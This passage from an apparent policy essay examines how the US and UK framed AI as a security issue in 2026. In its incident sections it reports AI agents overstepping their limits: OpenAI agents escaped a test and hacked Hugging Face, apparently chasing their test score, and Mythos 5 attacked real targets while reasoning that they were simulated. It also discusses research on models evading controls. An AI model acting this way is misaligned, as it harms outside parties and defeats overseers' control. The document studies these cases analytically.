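The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Under a mid-October charter, it is to put the Accord into practice and the Pentagon is to write the protocols for reporting AI incidents. It has 120 days to produce a report, so the deadline falls in February 2027.

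Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy looks like securitization, and Toh interprets the appointments that way. He told the Associated Press that they frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The membership partly supports his reading. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital might expect to report it to a civilian regulator, but the companies' reports would follow rules written by a department that is also one of their customers.

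The remaining evidence points to something milder. Nobody on the Force received new legal powers over companies. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which intelligence agencies seldom do. He described its purpose almost entirely in terms of success, whereas speakers who want emergency powers normally begin by describing an emergency. He said the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

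### Mandatory review by the NSA

Some members of Congress think a voluntary system is too weak. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after any substantial modification, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

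The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend to 60. The review in Trump's order lasts 30 days, and the one in the draft he abandoned would have lasted 90. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That last provision shows that Gottheimer and Lawler treat review as licensing officials often do, as a useful check whose costs to business need a limit. Legislators who thought most new models threatened the country's survival would have set the default the other way, because a model that could help kill thousands of people is no safer when the reviewing office is short of staff.

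Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong for weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is secret. The need for clearances also means that a secret agency would make binding recommendations about commercial products, for reasons it might not be able to share.

The bill would require more of companies than anything Trump has signed, but it is less exceptional than the export controls because Congress would debate it, its scope and deadlines would be public, and the same rules would apply to every developer. Whether mandatory review would be justified is a separate question from whether it breaks normal rules. Mandatory testing does not have to rest on a security argument. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, introduced earlier, would also require developers to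 evaluate some models before deployment.

Gottheimer announced a second bill on the same day in September. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which he introduced on 1 October with the New York Republican Nick LaLota, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The ban is based on a model's origin, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by doing well on a security test. Supporters could argue that testers may be unable to find a well-hidden backdoor, which would make origin the best evidence available. The bill would not stop private companies from using the models.

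Both bills went to House committees, and neither had become law by the end of November.

### Britain's warning to the prime minister

British ministers approached AI security mostly through advice and appointments. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also named Leung security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The notice mentions strategic advice on safety and security but doesn't mention any powers.

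The strongest official warning came from the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November at Burnham's request. They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, which had brought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement much closer in recent months. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors also wrote of the existing safeguards that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

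The directors' main subject was loss of control. They named no enemy, described a condition that could lead to harm, admitted their uncertainty and addressed the politicians who could take precautions. Although their institute has "security" in its name, this is risk language in Olaf Corry's sense.

Burnham was more dramatic. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the world was at a tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always remain in control of AI. That is close to a macrosecuritizing move, since the danger comes from the technology and everyone needs protection from it. What he proposed was diplomacy and administration:

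- a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair;
- a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain leads in 2027;
- international standards drafted by the institute;
- an offer to help companies and other countries evaluate models.

He asked companies to be transparent and announced no power to make them so. He also told MPs that it was "not all doom".

The warning came just after a cyberattack had forced parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, though investigators had not yet identified the attackers. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then advised people to open a second bank account, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed this kind of appeal to everyday life in talk about cyber security. But the attack and the letter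 concerned different risks. Criminals or a hostile state may have used AI against the ministry, but that would reveal little about whether people can control a self-improving system.

### Has the audience accepted it?

Most of these measures needed very little consent. Trump could sign an order, create a task force and silence a testing unit without a vote. Congress had in effect consented to the export controls in advance, when it passed a 2018 law with other technologies in mind. This is a good example of how urgency becomes part of institutions when a threat persists, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. Officials used an old acceptance of security measures on a new subject, without having to win the argument again.

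Congress is divided but has responded. Members asked about CAISI's silence, and a bipartisan pair wants to make review legally required rather than voluntary. Senate appropriators proposed about $77 million more for the government's cybersecurity agency. A committee referral and a proposed budget increase are normal politics, so Congress has taken the danger seriously without yet accepting exceptional measures.

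The companies accepted much of the claim but disputed the method. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. OpenAI told CNN that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default, and it had lobbied to preserve CAISI. Self-interest may have played a part, since large companies can cope with a testing regime better than small ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's compliance in June is poor evidence of agreement, because Anthropic was under a legal order and OpenAI wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

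Courts have considered only the Pentagon's designation, and the early rulings are mixed. The export controls ended before any judge ruled on them. In polls, a large majority of Americans want stricter limits on AI, but this does not mean that they want the NSA to set those limits or that they approve of secret tests.

British MPs have mostly pushed for more openness and firmer rules. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Another letter published by the UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On this evidence, neither legislature has accepted a claim that AI lies outside normal politics, and both seem more inclined to make it part of normal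 politics.

### Fear of the race or fear of the technology

American officials may have been more afraid of losing the race than of AI itself. Trump abandoned the first order to protect the American lead, and the second gave reviewers a third as much time. In the order's opening lines, he credited the country's success partly to its refusal to "stifle" innovation. Lutnick said two weeks of work to fix the dangers in Fable would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

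The export controls are the main evidence against this reading. For 18 days the government kept two of America's best models from paying customers, and it angered allies who had begun to depend on them. An administration that cared only about winning would not have done this to its own side. Defenders of the reading can point out that the directive was aimed at foreigners and that Reuters mentions fears about military intelligence users in China and Russia. But the jailbreak would have worried officials even if China had no AI industry.

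The administration seems to have had no single view. According to Hindustan Times, in June Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models, while White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow everyone down. A jailbreak report gave the first group a chance to press its case. Within two weeks, official statements again reflected the second group's concern, when a Commerce Department spokesman praised how quickly the government had protected both American security and America's place as "the global leader in AI".

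## Misalignment and structural risk, which have no adversary

When American officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, they were worried about hackers who might get past the safeguards and foreign customers with links to China. Some dangers of AI involve no such adversary. A misaligned model can pursue a goal no one wants it to pursue, and a whole industry can test its products too quickly without anyone in particular deciding that it should.

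Critics argue that the security framing leads officials to look for someone who intends harm, so they give less attention, money and legislation to risks that involve no such person, such as misalignment and structural risk.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who treat an issue as a matter of security look for someone who intends harm.
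2. Misalignment and structural risk involve no such person.
3. Governments have limited attention, money and legislative time, and spend them first on the dangers they are looking for.
4. Therefore, when a government adopts the security framing, misalignment and structural risk get less than they otherwise would.

The claim that security officials look for a culprit is partly true. Wæver thought security had traditionally been about one will trying to override another. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from an American advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, makes a similar point about ordinary English, in which people speak of safety when a thing could be faulty, as in aviation, and of security when they fear an attack. But governments also plan for emergencies that nobody intends. Britain's National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies the government prepares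 for, includes pandemics and severe weather as well as terrorism. So the claim describes a tendency, and it probably fits ministers' speeches better than the work of their technical staff.

Almost by definition, no one intends the harm from structural risk. Misalignment is a less clear case. No person wants the harm, but a misaligned model may deceive people and break into computers much as a hostile person would. If officials treat the model as the adversary, misalignment fits a security frame, though perhaps not helpfully.

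The premise about limited resources assumes that the total budget is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute spends 30% of a £10 million budget on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If a security label raised the budget to £60 million and alignment's share fell to 10%, alignment funding would still double from £3 million to £6 million, though critics could fairly complain about the institute's priorities.

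### What the renamed institutes study

The best evidence for the argument comes from the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the change as a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". Every AI risk that Howard Lutnick named for CAISI, from chemical weapons to malign foreign influence, suggests a person or state that wants to do damage. CAISI's staff have still looked at misaligned agents, but without any encouragement from Lutnick, who set their priorities.

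The Center for AI Policy expected the same narrowing in Britain. On the day Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name, it wrote that the new focus would be limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It was worried about systems that do not work as people expect, and compared worrying only about misuse to checking who an aeroplane's pilot is but not whether the aeroplane is safe. If governments and companies hand more decisions to AI, it argued, a malfunction in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market could be devastating even if nobody intended harm.

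That was a reasonable inference from the press release, which did not mention loss of control. However, the research agenda that the institute published less than three months later contradicted that inference. (techUK (2025), a trade association, summarised the agenda on 6 May.) AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could help people make weapons as well as medicines), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares them with the institute's earlier and later topics.

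| Source of the harm | Before February 2025 | Agenda of May 2025 | Areas named in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who misuse AI | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; safeguards | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse; safeguards | Cyber misuse, safeguards |
| AI systems that act against people's intentions | Loss of control, autonomous capabilities | Autonomous systems; alignment and control | Alignment, control, autonomy |
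| The spread of AI through society | Societal impacts, including bias | Societal resilience, human influence | Societal resilience, human influence |

The first column combines the institute's 2023 founding paper with an older AISI description of its work, and the last column comes from the AI Security Institute's website. After the change of name, the institute kept the subjects that have no adversary, except bias, and misalignment became more prominent. By 2026 it treated alignment, control and autonomy as separate areas of research.

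The work on autonomous systems is substantive. The staff planned to study whether models could get around the controls on them and whether they were inclined to try. They had built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. To map what could go wrong, they borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, which the Center for AI Policy itself uses as examples of fields concerned with safety.

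The institute also began to test for misalignment directly. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that most tests measure what a model can do, whereas an alignment test has to establish whether it will misbehave. That is harder to establish. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

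The institute's published agenda may make its work on misuse look smaller than it is, because its staff wrote that they could not publish the full scope of their research and left out all details of dual-use science. The institute also described more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills, but tests and tasks are different units, so this number does not show that hacking received more effort than the 50 tasks on self-copying.

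The Center for AI Policy was thus mostly wrong about misalignment in Britain. It was closer to the truth about ordinary unreliability, such as a system giving a doctor a wrong answer without pursuing any goal of its own. The agenda lists harm to health or security from unreliable outputs as one of six examples under societal resilience. Outside the institute, techUK summarised the priority areas as ones where "AI misuse" could cause harm, although the agenda covers systems that act without meaningful human oversight.

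### What alignment research received

Spending is harder to compare because the institute's overall budgets do not show what each topic received. Grants to outside researchers are a partial guide. In May 2024, nine months before the renaming, the government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which meant protecting society and its institutions from the effects of AI. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, mainly to fund outside research on alignment.

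The fund grew to £27 million in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and others also gave support. When the UK government launched the project, it had advertised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

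So the institute raised more money for alignment after it dropped "safety" from its name. This goes against the argument, at least on attention and money, though the sums are small. Even if the British state had paid for everything except OpenAI's share, the grants would come to about 6% of the £360 million behind the institute. That understates the institute's total spending on misalignment, since it leaves out the salaries of its own alignment and control staff.

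Funding was also less steady than ministers had suggested. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants, and in March AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect it that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and the reason may have been mundane. As a result, no new round was open to applicants during the months when misaligned behaviour was in the news almost every week.

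### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the national security think tank CNAS, called this the first publicly known case of its kind and stressed that "No human directed this intrusion." OpenAI traced the incident mainly to an unreleased, highly capable research model. It wrote that the models, running with reduced safeguards, had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

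METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August 2026. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI had wanted the agents to do well on a test of hacking, but nobody had wanted this attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then had its own incident during a cyber test on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the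 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute found no real-world harm.

Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts in its own records and disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* adds that the models had internet access in these tests because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and that one model stopped on its own when it recognised it was acting without authorisation.

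These tests ran under unusual conditions, and the British institute asked people to interpret its results "with caution and nuance". Most users never use a model with its safeguards switched off. Even so, the incidents are the hardest test of the no-adversary argument so far. The harm, or attempted harm, was a break-in, the most familiar kind of security threat, but there was no culprit in the usual sense.

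### When the model is the intruder

The British institute responded much as an organisation would to a human intruder. According to Eastern Eye, it reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator, suspended further testing of Mythos, and tightened its controls. OpenAI called in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its findings.

It is right to do these things first. An investigator who spent a week studying a model's reasoning while the model still had internet access would be negligent. As AISI (2026) later put it, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models inside it behave as expected.

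But the comparison with a burglar fails after that, because the AI company trained the model itself and will soon train another. If it only repairs the test environment, the tendency that caused the trouble remains in the weights. Customers may then run thousands of copies in offices and hospitals with far weaker defences than a laboratory.

The institute's own list of research priorities makes this distinction. One priority is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security" even when they attempt them, and another is how to design systems that do not attempt them. Breach reports and containment help stop harmful actions but contribute very little to designing such systems. They may even make that design work look unnecessary, because an incident appears to be over once the breach is closed.

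Thinking of the model as an intruder can also suggest the wrong motive. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express (*why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models*) that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". That may be a fair description of what they did, but it doesn't show that they were hostile. METR's finding about the scoring suggests a more ordinary explanation, that developers reward models for good results and end up with models that pursue results too hard. The security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that this was "genie behavior", meaning that the system grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. Defences against intruders are of limited use here, because the instructions come from the system's owner.

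### Did governments ask why?

In Britain, the institute described the incident on 4 August as part of "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm could now arise without deliberate misuse. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute was examining the incident from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives. On 23 October it published the results of the alignment work, and Anthropic published a separate analysis.

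The institute's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the real software project for part of the simulation. They gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the extra information did not change how often the model attacked. The model often agreed that the attack would cause harm and then went ahead. When its reasoning was wrong, it always mistook real targets for simulated ones, never the reverse, which allowed it to continue. The institute called this motivated reasoning and took the one-sided errors as a sign of a bias from training.

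Anthropic replayed the test from a point in the transcript where the original model was about to attack. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Because of that starting point, the 83% does not measure how often Mythos 5 would attack in general. But the models behaved very differently in the same situation, so the test environment does not fully explain the attack.

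Clearer labels on real targets would have helped if Mythos 5 had really confused a test with real life. The institute's result suggests that they would not have helped, so changing only the test environment would have left the main problem unsolved.

Still, the institute had only the finished model to work with. It gets no information on how companies train their leading models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out, so it could find signs of a training bias but could not trace it to a particular part of the training. Only Anthropic could do that, and although Britain had asked why, it had no power to make a company answer.

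Its politicians were slower. In August, Narayan answered that testing was vital and that the institute had caught the behaviour quickly. By the end of November, Andy Burnham had come closer to addressing the question. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails, the first being that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene. The others were openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The list puts alignment and control ahead of keeping AI away from criminals, which comes at the end of the fourth guardrail. A day or two earlier, the institute's directors had warned Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

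American officials showed much less public interest in the cause. Neither the White House Accord nor the American AI Security Act would require a company to explain why its model had attacked someone, although the bill would give the NSA information about training that its staff could use to look into the question. At least in public, officials left that question to the companies and METR.

The argument that a security framing neglects risks with no adversary fits federal policy in Washington better than it fits law elsewhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that evade human control by deception, and President Trump revoked it without putting anything similar in its place. California's 2025 law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do cover loss of control. Both also cover weapons and cyberattacks, so legislators can evidently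 address the two kinds of risk together.

### What security institutions brought to alignment

Defenders of the security framing can reply that alignment research was small and had few resources, and that security institutions gave it support it badly needed. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the money a meaningful addition and compared it with around $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough".

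The institute also has more than 100 technical staff, some formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies let it test models before release, which few university researchers could expect. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

The July incident supports this reply better than any budget does. The institute's staff were testing whether a model could help hackers when security specialists noticed odd network traffic. The institute then had the evidence and expertise to study the model's reasoning. The alignment study would not have happened without the cyber test, and people who know how intruders behave are well placed to notice similar behavior in a model.

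Two things make it difficult to give the word "security" the credit. First, the British institute was larger than its American counterpart before either changed its name, and its founders put loss of control on its list in 2023. Second, its alignment team described its aims in terms that had little to do with criminals or foreign states. A May 2025 AISI post described the danger as AI systems that autonomously pursue a harmful course of action outside human control, and warned that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A government that took this danger seriously could have paid for the research under either name.

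The new name may have protected the work politically, though. Kyle could tell generals in Munich that losing control of AI must be avoided at all costs, while the US vice president was dismissing talk of safety. It is hard to know whether the institute would have kept its budget under the old name, but it would plausibly have been more vulnerable.

### Jobs, racing and the concentration of power

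The reply is much weaker for structural risk. Hacking skills help in testing a model that might break into a computer, but they don't help anyone decide what to do about unemployment or a race between companies.

Job losses have received the most attention of the three structural risks. The AI Security Institute's agenda describes societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025" and includes changes in the labour market among the risks to monitor. The societal resilience team tracks how businesses and the public use AI, and reports to the government. Institute staff say they borrow methods from the social sciences as well as from AI research. In the *International AI Safety Report*, for which institute staff serve in the secretariat, Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to labour market effects. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research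 priorities, also has a part on societal resilience, alongside those on risk assessment and control.

The British agenda's wording changes the problem slightly, however. It refers to "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market". In securitization terms the referent object is the economy, so a translator who loses her livelihood at 50 counts only if enough others lose theirs at the same time. A labour ministry would start with her and consider retraining and benefits. The agenda did leave room for this, since the team planned to develop remedies with experts outside government, but its first task is to measure risks to the country.

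Racing between developers fits the security framing worse. Suppose two companies would each like to spend six months testing a new model, but each expects the other to release after three. Both will be tempted to release early. There is no adversary to stop, and the usual remedy is a common rule that makes both companies wait.

A government concerned with national security may not want such a rule. The Associated Press reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national and economic security priority, and he has dismissed international guardrails. He cancelled the first version of his own order on frontier models because he feared for the American lead. The state that speaks for security is therefore one of the causes of the racing, and it has no reason to list itself among the threats. Neither the British agenda's examples of large-scale risks nor Burnham's four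 guardrails include racing, though a G20 agreement on control might slow the companies as a side effect.

This criticism applies more strongly to national securitization than to security framing in general. A government that saw AI itself as the threat to everyone would have good reason to worry about racing, and Amodei's proposal in September that the industry coordinate its pace came from that kind of worry.

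Concentration of power has received the least attention of these risks. The danger is that a few companies or officials come to control systems that everyone else depends on, or that give them an overwhelming advantage over their opponents. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions it in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report has no chapter on it. The British institute doesn't include it among its examples either, though its staff study how AI could manipulate people for commercial or political ends.

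Security measures can add to this danger. In June 2026 the US government decided which hundred or so American institutions could use Mythos. Even if the aim was to keep a hacking tool out of the wrong hands, the decision also gave those institutions an advantage over everyone left out. Mandatory review by the NSA would give a secret agency influence over which products reach the market. These measures may do more good than harm, but somebody has to assess the harm, and the officials who run the measures are badly placed to do it. The British institute is part of a government department, so if its staff concluded that a security policy was concentrating power, they would have to report this to the government that had adopted it.

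## Objections from AI ethics and civil liberties

Many critics of the security framing work on discrimination, policing, privacy and weapons, and are more concerned with what governments and companies already do with AI than with AI escaping human control. They complain that bias and similar harms are no longer on the agenda, that AI companies use the word "safety" to weaken military standards, that appeals to security make surveillance easier, and that secrecy leaves nobody accountable for mistakes. The evidence differs for each complaint, and governments have better answers to some than to others.

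### Bias and other present harms

When Peter Kyle took bias off the British institute's agenda in February 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies how AI and data affect people, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been explicitly cut, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had committed itself to tackling such risks through the government institute, and he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. Rishi Sunak had made that commitment when he said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

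Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with help from software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials who looked only for people misusing AI would probably have missed this, because the state was using the software as intended and believed it was catching criminals.

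Some people in the security business had similar doubts. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against sorting problems neatly into "bias" and "content". He feared that politicians would come to treat AI safety as a form of censorship, but he doubted that the new names would matter much, since he thought previous efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne noted that British work on preventing AI-generated child abuse images seemed to be continuing.

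In the DSIT letter to Parliament, Kyle answered that other parts of his department dealt with bias. One of the two programmes he named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a grant competition that opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, about a thousandth of the institute's £360 million in funding. The competition funded projects to reduce bias in particular systems, which is a much smaller task than testing the leading models for bias.

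A year later the government relied more on existing law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, that equality and data protection laws applied to AI just as they did to older statistical methods. His department had written that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", according to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

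The law has sometimes worked as a safeguard. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. But Ed Bridges, backed by the campaign group Liberty, had to go to court to get that ruling, and the force had been using the software since 2017. The duty also applies mainly to public bodies.

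The committee's members raised other gaps. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities. Chi Onwurah asked about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen a single analysis of that kind, and that he could not speak for regulators outside his department. At an earlier hearing, Birtwistle had said that Britain had no regulator for recruitment or for large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax administration, the areas where the Dutch scandal happened (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

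Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI and none devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told MPs they needed more money and closer cooperation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said the problems AI poses for privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

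Ministers still act on some present harms, so the objection is too broad if it means that all of them have lost their place. Narayan told the committee that ministers had made encouraging suicide or self-harm online a priority offence and were seeking powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law. He also welcomed what he saw as a shift in the international debate from "very long-term" questions towards child safety and violence against women and girls. Ministers act on these harms partly because they can meet the victims or their parents, as Narayan had. Bias is harder to see, because a rejected job applicant rarely knows that software rejected other people like her, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions.

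### Safety language and military standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. They expect this to lead to worse military equipment.

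Their account begins with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of technological risk. In the process they draw from his work, the order of the steps matters:

1. Society decides, through its legislators and regulators, how much harm it will tolerate in return for a technology's benefits.
2. Officials turn that tolerance into a threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act.
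3. Engineers measure the risk of a particular system in a particular setting and show whether it is below the threshold.

Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. That would be 100 deaths a year in a city of a million, and he wanted designers to aim far lower. Engineers also set limits for individual safeguards, such as a valve that must shut when a reactor overheats. They use four safety integrity levels, which the table converts into failures per 100,000 uses.

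| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 to 10 |

AI safeguards fall far short of the standards in the lower rows. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the American reference models complied with 8% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. A valve that failed that often would reach only SIL 1. The comparison is loose because the testers were trying to make the safeguard fail, but a military system also has enemies trying to do that.

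Starr also thought that the way a society counts harm reflects its politics. On a collective scale, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. On an individual scale, the first is worse, because each further day harms a person more than the last. He thought that autocracies and armies lean towards the collective scale, while democracies use both. He also thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

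They call the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism" and give several examples:

- Safety, to an engineer, means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. AI developers often mean that a model follows human intentions, or that its dangerous abilities do not spread.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Google DeepMind instead described setting a robustness target on the basis of a safety case, which reverses the order, since the case should show that the system meets a target that already exists.
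- Red-teaming, in cybersecurity, is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the word for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

Critics fear that an officer approving a new system will read that it has a safety case and assume this means what it would mean for an aircraft. The army could then field a general-purpose model that nobody has properly tested for the job. Enemies may be able to tamper with its training data or extract sensitive information from the model, especially if the military version shares parts with the commercial one.

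Errors also accumulate. Suppose one AI tool translates an intercepted call, a second uses the translation to pick a target, and a third estimates how many civilians are nearby. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Israel's war in Gaza, where an algorithm estimated the number of civilians from mobile phone data but ignored phones that were switched off and children without phones. An army that adopted such tools to stay ahead of China could end up weaker than if it had waited. Since civilian standards often follow military ones, hospitals and power stations might end up with the same low thresholds.

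They find the same confusion in Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech. Vance said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as "reliable power plants". Power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety. This is a good point whether or not AI companies use the word "safety" correctly.

Khlaaf gave a related warning about Britain in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. The renamed institute had announced a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and she welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of military AI. But she feared that superficial tests would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". The institute can reply that it has never certified any system as safe, but a procurement officer may still take its involvement as approval.

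The most serious objection to this account is that part of it is out of date. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West called fears about AI's autonomous abilities speculative. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so there is now evidence for at least some of those fears.

They also group together people who want different things. They cite Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt among those who justify rapid adoption by the need to beat China. Hendrycks and Schmidt did want a stronger American AI industry, but they had just argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. A company that wants a Pentagon contract has a motive to favor loose standards, unlike a researcher who wants to slow down AI.

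Engineers' methods also need a defined use. A safety case can show that a translation tool is good enough for a particular command post, but it cannot establish whether a public chatbot will help a user make a pathogen. That requires testing what the model can do for any user. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking could improve such tests, so safety engineering and capability testing can work together.

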